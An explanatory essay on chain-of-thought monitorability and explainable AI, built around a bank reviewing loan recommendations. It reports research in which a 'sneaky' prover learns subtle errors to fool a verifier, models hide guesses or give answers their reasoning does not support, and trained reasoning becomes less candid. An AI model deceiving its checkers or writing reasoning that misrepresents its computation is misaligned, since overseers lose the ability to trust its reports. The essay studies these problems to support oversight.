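A reviewer at the bank has to check whether she can follow the text (legibility), whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage), and whether that reasoning actually produced the answer (faithfulness). A calculation of an applicant's income and rent could pass the first two checks even if the model's recommendation depended on the applicant's surname.

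### Scoring legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have a second language model grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Their instructions to the grader include examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. In the five below, the model gives the correct final answer, 5.

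| Reasoning before the answer | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works out √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a complete argument in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| Does the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| States only that √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the correct argument, then rejects it for an invented "Newton's law of triangles" that yields 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

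The last row gets full marks because the grader only checks that the necessary reasoning is somewhere in the text, where a person looking for bad reasoning could find it. A text with a perfect score can therefore contain errors, and may not even end up supporting the answer.

Emmons and colleagues grade only correct answers to hard problems. A model may not need written steps to solve an easy problem, so its text may be a rationalization. If a problem is hard enough that the model cannot solve it without those steps, they ought to appear in the text. Wrong answers often come with muddled text, so grading them would confuse a model's ability with its legibility.

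They tested five models of the time on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Average scores ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 per cent of the maximum for legibility and from 95.3 to 99.4 per cent for coverage. The grader still found lapses. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes argued for one solution and then gave a different one as its answer.

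These scores are encouraging, but they are a language model's estimates of what a person could follow. A capable grader may fill in a missing step that a loan officer could not. The results may also not apply to newer models, which could do more of their work outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential reasoning.

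Asking readers to use the text is a stricter test than asking them to rate it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives other language models the reasoning for a mathematical word problem, cut off before the answer, and has them predict the answer. This is forward simulation with language models as the readers, and a bank could run the same test with loan officers.

None of these measures shows whether the reasoning produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues do not try to measure that, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. (Networks that researchers train to have readable internals are still too small to help.)

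### Which steps changed the answer

Researchers can test faithfulness indirectly by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Earlier studies found that models often follow such hints without mentioning them. This test gives a single result for the whole response, whereas *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of each step.

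They stop a model's reasoning just before a step, let the model finish 50 times from there, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. They do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

advantage = P(original answer, with the step) − P(original answer, without it)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This step did not change the chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent because it uncovered a wrong sign in the coordinates. A reader would have had little reason to think one remark mattered more than the other.

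Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95 per cent sure that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. About 2 per cent of the steps written by one small model met this standard. They trained other language models to find these steps from the text alone, and looked at the 0.5 per cent of steps that each model ranked highest. When the original answer was wrong, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps picked by the better models were consequential, close to the maximum of 61 or 62 per cent possible given the noise in the measurements. When the answer was right, only 8 to 16 per cent were consequential, compared with a possible 72 per cent.

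The small models often arrived at a wrong answer suddenly, in the line that stated it, so a reader could do well by flagging that line. This may explain part of the difference. A mistake may also be easier to spot than an important step in a correct solution, because the step's importance depends on what the model would have written otherwise, which the reader cannot see.

A reviewer should not dismiss a step because it has no advantage, since it may still be necessary to the argument. If the model would subtract the rent from the applicant's income in every continuation, writing down the subtraction does not change the odds, even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues used language models rather than people as readers, and took most of their measurements from small models.

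The hint test was repeated on 100 stories in which readers strongly agreed that the author had behaved badly. A hint that the author was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37 to 95 per cent. It also reduced the share of responses containing a consequential step from 58 to 15 per cent. The model still wrote out its reasoning after the hint, but its answer was usually settled from the start.

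### The legibility tax

Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, but the best-known attempt reduced accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model without this goal, rewarding it only for getting school mathematics problems right. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

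They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but those solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

Each round of training has three steps.

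1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions with known answers, half of them wrong, until it tends to score the correct ones higher.
2. They train the prover against this verifier in both roles.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, reset both models to their original state, and begin the next round.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 1 and 0. The average is 1.5, so the top two are above it by 1.5 and 0.5. If the top solution is correct and the second is wrong, the helpful prover receives +1.5 and −0.5 for them, while the sneaky prover receives −1.5 and +0.5. Either prover receives −1 for each solution below the average, because those solutions failed to convince the verifier.

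The sneaky prover's early successes were crude, and one rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". Once the verifier had trained on such solutions, the sneaky prover needed subtler mistakes. In a later round, it had to work out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that mistake.

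Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. People became slower and less accurate as the model was trained for correctness alone. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's. Training the prover with a verifier far weaker than any person had therefore made its solutions easier for people to judge.

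The helpful prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy on school problems at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

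The experiment used only one kind of problem, and the training required known correct answers, which the bank doesn't have for letters from self-employed gardeners. The claim that the sneaky prover also became better at fooling people is based on a pilot with ten participants. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

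The tax may arise because the same text has to help the model solve a problem and help a person check the solution, and these purposes may require different wording. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model for each purpose, and Kim and Lee tried it.

Researchers first trained a model, the solver, solely to get answers right. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work as a solution that a small verifier could check, without changing the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which was told the true answer, learned to argue for wrong ones.

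| Model | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so accuracy barely fell. The gap of more than 30 points between the last two rows probably overstates the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score.

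The translated solutions were generally shorter and better structured, but nobody tested them with people or measured whether readers could judge them more accurately. The solver got 43 per cent of the problems wrong, and the translator was meant to keep those answers too, so readers benefit only if they can reject the translated arguments for wrong answers.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's work. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness in the sense used so far, because the translator's text is a post-hoc explanation that may reach the answer by a different route. For a mathematics problem this hardly matters, since a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. For a loan application, the translator could give a respectable argument for a refusal that the solver reached on other grounds.

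### Training the reasoning to be informative

Legibility can also conflict with efficiency. Long reasoning costs money to generate, so developers train models to keep it short, and the shorter text may leave out steps that a reader needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their combined score, out of 4, was the square root of legibility times coverage. On a set of hard science questions, it fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps of training for brevity.

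They then trained the model so that its reasoning would reveal more about its output. For one prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain depends on how much more probable it makes its own output than the chains do on average:

reward = log [ P(output, given its own chain) ÷ average P(output, given each chain) ]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output's own chain were so vague that the output had a probability of 0.3 after all four chains, the reward would be log(1), or zero. Anwar and colleagues also divide by the output's length and concentrate the training on the least informative chains.

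A model could in principle earn this reward with a private code, for example by starting its reasoning with "Well" whenever the output will be B. To discourage this, the training method penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of reasoning, so that the chain keeps roughly the meaning it had for the original model.

The training regained 56 per cent of the lost score while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length, and it preserved or improved accuracy on the two other test sets. This is a much better trade-off than the 2024 one, though the training mostly restored steps that earlier training had removed. The evidence that the reasoning also had more effect on the answers is weaker. The share of responses with a consequential passage rose from 37 to 42 per cent, but the margins of error overlap widely and the responses had grown by almost half. Anwar and colleagues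 say that legibility still needs separate progress, because text can carry information that people cannot easily understand.

Making the answer depend on the reasoning may even improve accuracy. *CRoS* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning that causally contributes to the answer. It measures that contribution by scrambling the chain of thought without altering the content of each step. On problems unlike those in training, its models got 46.8 per cent right, compared with 41.8 per cent for models rewarded only for correct answers. The extra reward discourages shortcuts that work on familiar problems but fail on new ones.

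Rewarding a model directly for readable text is riskier. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) leans against requiring chains of thought to remain in fairly normal English. A little pressure might keep the text readable without harm, but training could also produce readable text that misrepresents the computation behind it. Emmons and colleagues similarly advise developers not to train on their legibility and coverage scores, because a score tends to stop measuring what it was meant to once it becomes a target. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which penalizing what a model wrote in its reasoning made that reasoning less candid.

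### A result that anyone can check

People can sometimes establish that an answer is right without following any reasoning. In July 2026, an AI system helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps stretch or shrink volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, which guarantees that points close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that under such a map no two points land on the same spot, however far apart.

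The counterexample is a short formula that turns three numbers into three others. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point. Its third output is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

and for the second of these points this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. It is also 0 for the other two. A patient reader can check the remaining outputs in a few minutes, and then the volume factor, which is constant.

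Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They record that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample on 20 July. He credited Akhil Mathew with raising the question and Claude Fable, an AI system, with work that led to the answer. Others published checks in Lean, another such program, the same day.

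None of this explained why the formula works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the formula looks like "a massive miracle" when presented this way. The volume factor is constant only if 1,329 coefficients, which could have had any value, are all zero. The formula has far fewer coefficients to adjust, so nobody would expect to find it by brute force.

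Tao wrote his post to understand the result, building on explanations that others had found after the announcement. The idea is to multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Any of the three factors of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can serve as the linear one, so three such pairs produce this cubic, and three points map to the same point. If the linear expression and the quadratic share no root, a small change to them leaves it clear which factor was the linear one, so nearby points map to different points.

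In one step, the pairs have to form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which happens only for a particular kind of slice through the set of cubics. Tao proves this by calculation but writes, "I do not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle."

The mathematicians therefore had a verified result before they understood it, and they now understand most of it. Even a complete explanation of the map would not describe how Claude Fable found it. Mathematicians don't need to understand the map or how it was found to know that the conjecture is false. They still want to understand the map, because doing so may help them decide where to look in the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

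A program can check that a loan applicant's income and debts were totaled correctly, but it can't confirm that refusing her was right, because that depends on how the bank weighs the risk of default against the harm of turning away someone who would have repaid.

### What a reviewer may infer

Suppose a gardener asks the bank to reconsider its refusal, and the language model writes that she earned €28,800 over the past year, or €2,400 a month. Rent and existing debts take €1,900, which leaves €500. The bank requires €600, so the model recommends upholding the refusal.

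The reviewer can compare the figures with the gardener's records, redo the sums and look up the €600 rule. If everything is correct, the bank has a sound argument for refusing the gardener under its rule, and the reviewer may adopt that argument as her own reason, whatever happened inside the model. She should check each number, because the paint solution would have passed a quick check of its overall logic. Experiments can measure how often fluent but wrong explanations persuade people.

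The reviewer cannot assume that the recommendation mentions everything relevant. The gardener's letter might say that she has signed a contract worth €400 a month from January. A recommendation that omits this can still be easy to read and seem complete, so the reviewer has to read the letter as well.

She also cannot infer that the calculation produced the recommendation. The bank's engineers can test this by changing the income in the model's written reasoning to €36,000 and letting it continue. The gardener would then have €1,100 left each month. If the model still recommends refusal, the calculation did not determine the recommendation. If the recommendation changes, the figure had some influence, but the gardener's surname or address might have had some too. To test for that, the engineers can change those details in the original letter and run the model 50 times on each version, since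 a single run may differ by chance.

One readable page also does not show that the model treats other applicants the same way. The model might average a gardener's income over 12 months and a consultant's over his best nine, and describe both calculations clearly. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would probably miss the difference. An auditor could find it by comparing many files, or by giving the model the same accounts under different occupations.

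These limits affect what the bank can tell the gardener. If the model's recommendation determines the outcome, sending her the model's written reasoning may not satisfy the GDPR, because the bank does not know whether that reasoning describes the procedure actually applied to her data. If the reviewer assesses the accounts and the letter herself and can reach a different conclusion, she can give the gardener her own reasons.

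## Testing whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can be clear and pass every faithfulness check without helping a loan officer make better decisions. The bank can find out whether it helps only by comparing officers' decisions with and without it. Researchers have run many such experiments, mostly on tasks other than lending.

### Three conditions, and some wrong advice

If officers who see the model's recommendation with an explanation judge applications better than officers who work unaided, the recommendation alone might account for all of the improvement. A test therefore needs three conditions: no aid, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with an explanation. Only the comparison between the last two measures what the explanation adds.

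The test also needs enough cases in which the AI is wrong. If the model is right about 38 of 40 applications, an officer who accepts every recommendation without reading the files scores 95 per cent, and may outscore a colleague who studies each one.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure this. Sixteen of them reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, but accuracy alone does not show whether people accepted bad advice or rejected good advice.

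In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided alone, saw the advice, and then decided again. Researchers can use the two decisions to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Suppose an officer is initially wrong on eight applications that the model gets right, and he switches to the model's answer on six of them. His relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. If he is initially right on another six applications that the model gets wrong, and he keeps his answer on three, his relative self-reliance is 50 per cent.

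A test should report both rates, because an officer who rejected all advice would never overrely on it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites experiments in which techniques for making people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance.

Researchers usually measure trust and satisfaction with questionnaires, and the answers need to be reported separately from the other results. A person may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, or distrust one she has to use for her job. Raees and Papangelis warn that such ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

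### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

People often assume that seeing how a model works makes its mistakes easier to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and only the model's presentation varied. Some had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight. Some saw the model's formula, and the rest had a black box. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

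In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, following the predictions more closely would have helped, because people with a model did worse than the model itself, though better than people without one.

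The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. People who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout in the earlier experiments, and that studying the apartment first had helped them notice it. In the fourth experiment, they therefore warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse if they had not been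 warned, but the formula made no significant difference among those who had.

The participants were lay people using one simple formula, so loan officers might not be distracted in the same way. Still, the results show that predicting what a model will do is a different skill from noticing its mistakes. The bank's test for applicants measures how well they can predict the model, which suits someone who wants to know what would change a decision. A loan officer needs to notice mistakes, and a model that passes the applicants' test could still make the officer's work worse.

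### What 27 articles add up to

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between two answers, with different people in each condition. The comparison of AI advice with explanations to no aid covers 4,589 participants, and the comparison to AI advice alone covers 7,706.

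The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to a common scale, the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between people. Suppose officers with advice alone get 75 per cent of applications right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A standardised difference of 0.5 in favour of explanations would mean that officers who also get explanations average 80 per cent.

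If scores follow a bell curve, the same number also shows how the average person with explanations ranks in the comparison group.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | The average person with explanations does better than |
|---|---|---|
| With no aid | 0.52 | 70% of people without aid |
| With AI advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 54% of people with advice alone |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | 52% |
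| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | 54% |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 61% |

The last three rows split the comparison with AI advice alone by the studies' risk of bias. This risk is higher if, for example, researchers did not report how they assigned people to groups, or excluded many participants afterwards. The higher the risk of bias, the larger the benefit the studies reported. In the 17 low-risk studies, the difference of 0.05 was not statistically significant. Leaving out only the high-risk studies reduced the overall difference to 0.07, which was no longer significant.

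Most of the gain over working unaided therefore seems to come from the advice. An effect of 0.09 would raise the accuracy of the officers in the example from 75 to 75.9 per cent, or about one extra correct decision in every 110 applications.

The type of explanation did not clearly matter. The difference was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but chance could account for the gaps between them. Results varied between studies more than chance would predict, though removing five unusual results eliminated most of that variation. Explanations thus made little difference in most of the studies.

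An average of 0.09 could also hide two larger, opposing effects. If an explanation leads people to follow the AI more often, they will do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, and Haag's measure combines the two.

Explanations are also only modestly linked to trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2. Differences in explainability would account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the usual convention.

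### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a prediction in a fluent paragraph instead of a chart of feature attributions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such paragraphs help people decide. The 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

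Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. Reliance on the AI did differ significantly, with people following it more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version had a smaller effect, perhaps because readers found it overdone.

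Marusich and colleagues then separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, so the explanations had made people less selective about which predictions they relied on. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests how accuracy could stay level while people's behaviour changed.

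In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by showing them one at a time. Twenty-seven students solved puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, revised their answer after seeing the AI's, and revised it again after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph or a heat map of the image.

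| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved the students' answers and the explanation did not, yet only the explanation made the students more confident. A bank that only asked its officers how confident they felt would wrongly conclude that the explanation had worked.

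The same researchers found a clear exception with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each of 80 students answered ten questions, and the AI was wrong on four. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent right. Those who also read its explanations got 72.5 per cent, more than the AI's 60 per cent. They accepted more of its correct answers (89.2 per cent against 62.5) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5 per cent against 27.5). Explanations written by human experts helped much less, and students who read them got 55.5 per cent right.

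This is what appropriate reliance should look like, although the students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument, whereas a reader has to turn a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. But the LSAT experiment used a newer AI model than the one that wrote the puzzle explanations, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference. Each condition had only 20 students, so a larger experiment should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

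### Small studies with clinicians

Most of this evidence comes from people with no expertise in the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Professionals might use explanations better because they can check them against what they already know.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight hospital clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from those an expert panel had recommended by an average of 1.14 units without aid, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Average confidence on a ten-point scale rose from 7.18 without aid to 7.79 with the AI's dose and 8.49 with the dose and an explanation.

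Practice may explain part of the drop in error, because the clinicians saw the same patients in every round and the rounds always came in the same order, though at least a week apart. Junior clinicians accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

The explanations were unusual because doctors had reviewed earlier versions and the researchers had added constraints to make them agree with medical knowledge. As a result, the explanations made more sense to clinicians, but the constraints could also hide medical errors the model had learned.

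In ten more cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they made no medical sense, without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The people who gain most from good explanations may therefore also be the most vulnerable to bad ones.

Clinicians' own views are a separate kind of evidence. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The clinicians valued explanations most for complex patients and inexperienced staff, and expected to need them less as they got to know a tool. When two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, the clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was right. A nurse who goes to the bedside after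 every alert can judge the patient for herself. But all the alerts in the interviews were correct, so the study does not show how an explanation would affect her response to a false one.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that these disappointing results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If an explanation is as hard to check as the answer, people will accept both without checking. An explanation does reduce overreliance when it makes checking easier.

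Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to work out an applicant's income from her bank statements. A note that income lowered her estimate by 0.12 does not shorten that work. A link to the payslip from which the bank took the figure might reduce it to 20 seconds, making him much more likely to check. Raees and Papangelis also describe evidence that people over-rely less when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, as with an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

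The LSAT result fits this argument, because a student can compare each step of an explanation with the passage. So does the example of the Norwegian clinicians, who used their graph to go back to particular seconds of a video. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, highlights a large experiment in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answers cited sources, or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites Fok and Weld (2024), who similarly argue that explanations rarely help because they do not let people verify the answer.

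In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a document. Some also saw relevant passages from the document, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking faster. The passages reduced reliance on the AI, but the explanations increased it and were associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. People can read an explanation quickly without comparing it with anything, so a test should measure both the errors they catch and the time they save.

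Haag's meta-analysis can't show whether Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, because it groups explanations by type, not by how much checking they save. In lending, easier checking helps people verify only the model's inputs, because no document shows whether the model's estimate is right.

### Benefits that these experiments do not measure

All this evidence is about people making decisions with an AI's help, and the main measure is accuracy. An explanation that doesn't improve accuracy could still be worth having for other reasons.

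None of these experiments tested contestability by giving a notice to someone whom a system had wrongly refused and recording whether she found the mistake and got the decision reversed. The bank could test this by giving volunteers a fictional applicant's papers and a refusal notice, with a wrong debt figure in the enclosed sheet. It would count how many noticed the error and how many then wrote an appeal that a reviewer accepted. It would compare these results with those of volunteers who received a notice without reasons.

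Debugging is another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew that their model would misprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because they could read its formula and see how much it added for each bathroom. The same formula distracted their participants, who were trying to price one apartment after another, while the researchers had time to study it and were looking for a weakness. A bank could therefore give its developers the full model without showing it to the officers.

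People may also learn from explanations over months, which a single-session study would not detect. Haag left out studies in which people saw an explanation, meant to help them with the next task, only after finishing the current one.

Explanations may also affect whether people use a system. If officers ignored an unexplained model but consulted an explained one, they would gain the larger benefit of having advice, even if they learned nothing from the explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

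### A test for the loan officer

The bank's officers see an application, the model's recommendation and, if the bank provides one, an explanation. The bank keeps officers in the process to catch wrong recommendations, so the test should measure whether the explanation helps them do that.

Thirty officers complete three rounds, at least a week apart, with a new set of 40 applications each time. They work one round unaided, one with recommendations alone and one with recommendations and explanations. The bank varies the order of the conditions and the set used in each, so that neither practice nor an easy set favours one condition. Officers have two minutes per application and see any recommendation from the start, as they would at work. If officers first decided alone, the bank could calculate the two reliance rates, but they might also be more alert than usual, as seems to have happened in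 the third apartment experiment.

The model is wrong about ten applications in each set. In six of them, the bank changes one of the model's inputs enough to reverse its recommendation, but leaves the true figure in the attached documents. In the other four, the inputs are correct, but the file contains something the model cannot use, such as a signed contract for new work. Three senior officers agree beforehand on the right decision for all 40 applications. The bank does not use repayment to identify the model's errors, since a sensible loan can still end in default.

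Before the first round, the bank writes down what counts as success. With explanations, officers must on average catch at least one more of the ten wrong recommendations than with recommendations alone, and wrongly reject at most one more of the 30 sound ones. If the change in errors caught typically varies by about two between officers, the average from 30 officers will be accurate to within about 0.7. The bank should not try to detect an effect as small as Haag's 0.09. That would take about 1,900 officers per group if the groups were separate, and such a small gain would hardly justify the cost of the explanations.

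The bank also records how long officers take and their ratings of trust and confidence, but neither rating counts towards success. In a short extra session, it attaches explanations from other people's applications to a few recommendations. If officers follow these recommendations as often as those with the correct explanations, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

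Suppose these are the average results.

| | No aid | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions where the model is right (of 30) | 24 | 27 | 29 |
| Right decisions where the model is wrong (of 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| All right decisions (of 40) | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.6 | 4.2 |

This is a failure. The explanation left overall accuracy unchanged and raised trust, but officers caught two fewer of the wrong recommendations.

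The model may be wrong far less often in daily work than in the test. If it is wrong about 5 applications in 100, these results imply that officers would get about 93 right with explanations and 88 without them. But the bank would get 95 right by accepting every recommendation without using officers. Explanations raise the officers' score by making them defer to the model, and the officers would catch fewer of the five mistakes with explanations than without them.

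The bank should therefore remove this explanation from the officers' screens. It could show the source document beside each figure and warn officers when an application is unlike those the model was trained on, then repeat the test with new applications. Refused applicants would still get their explanations, which the bank has to test separately.
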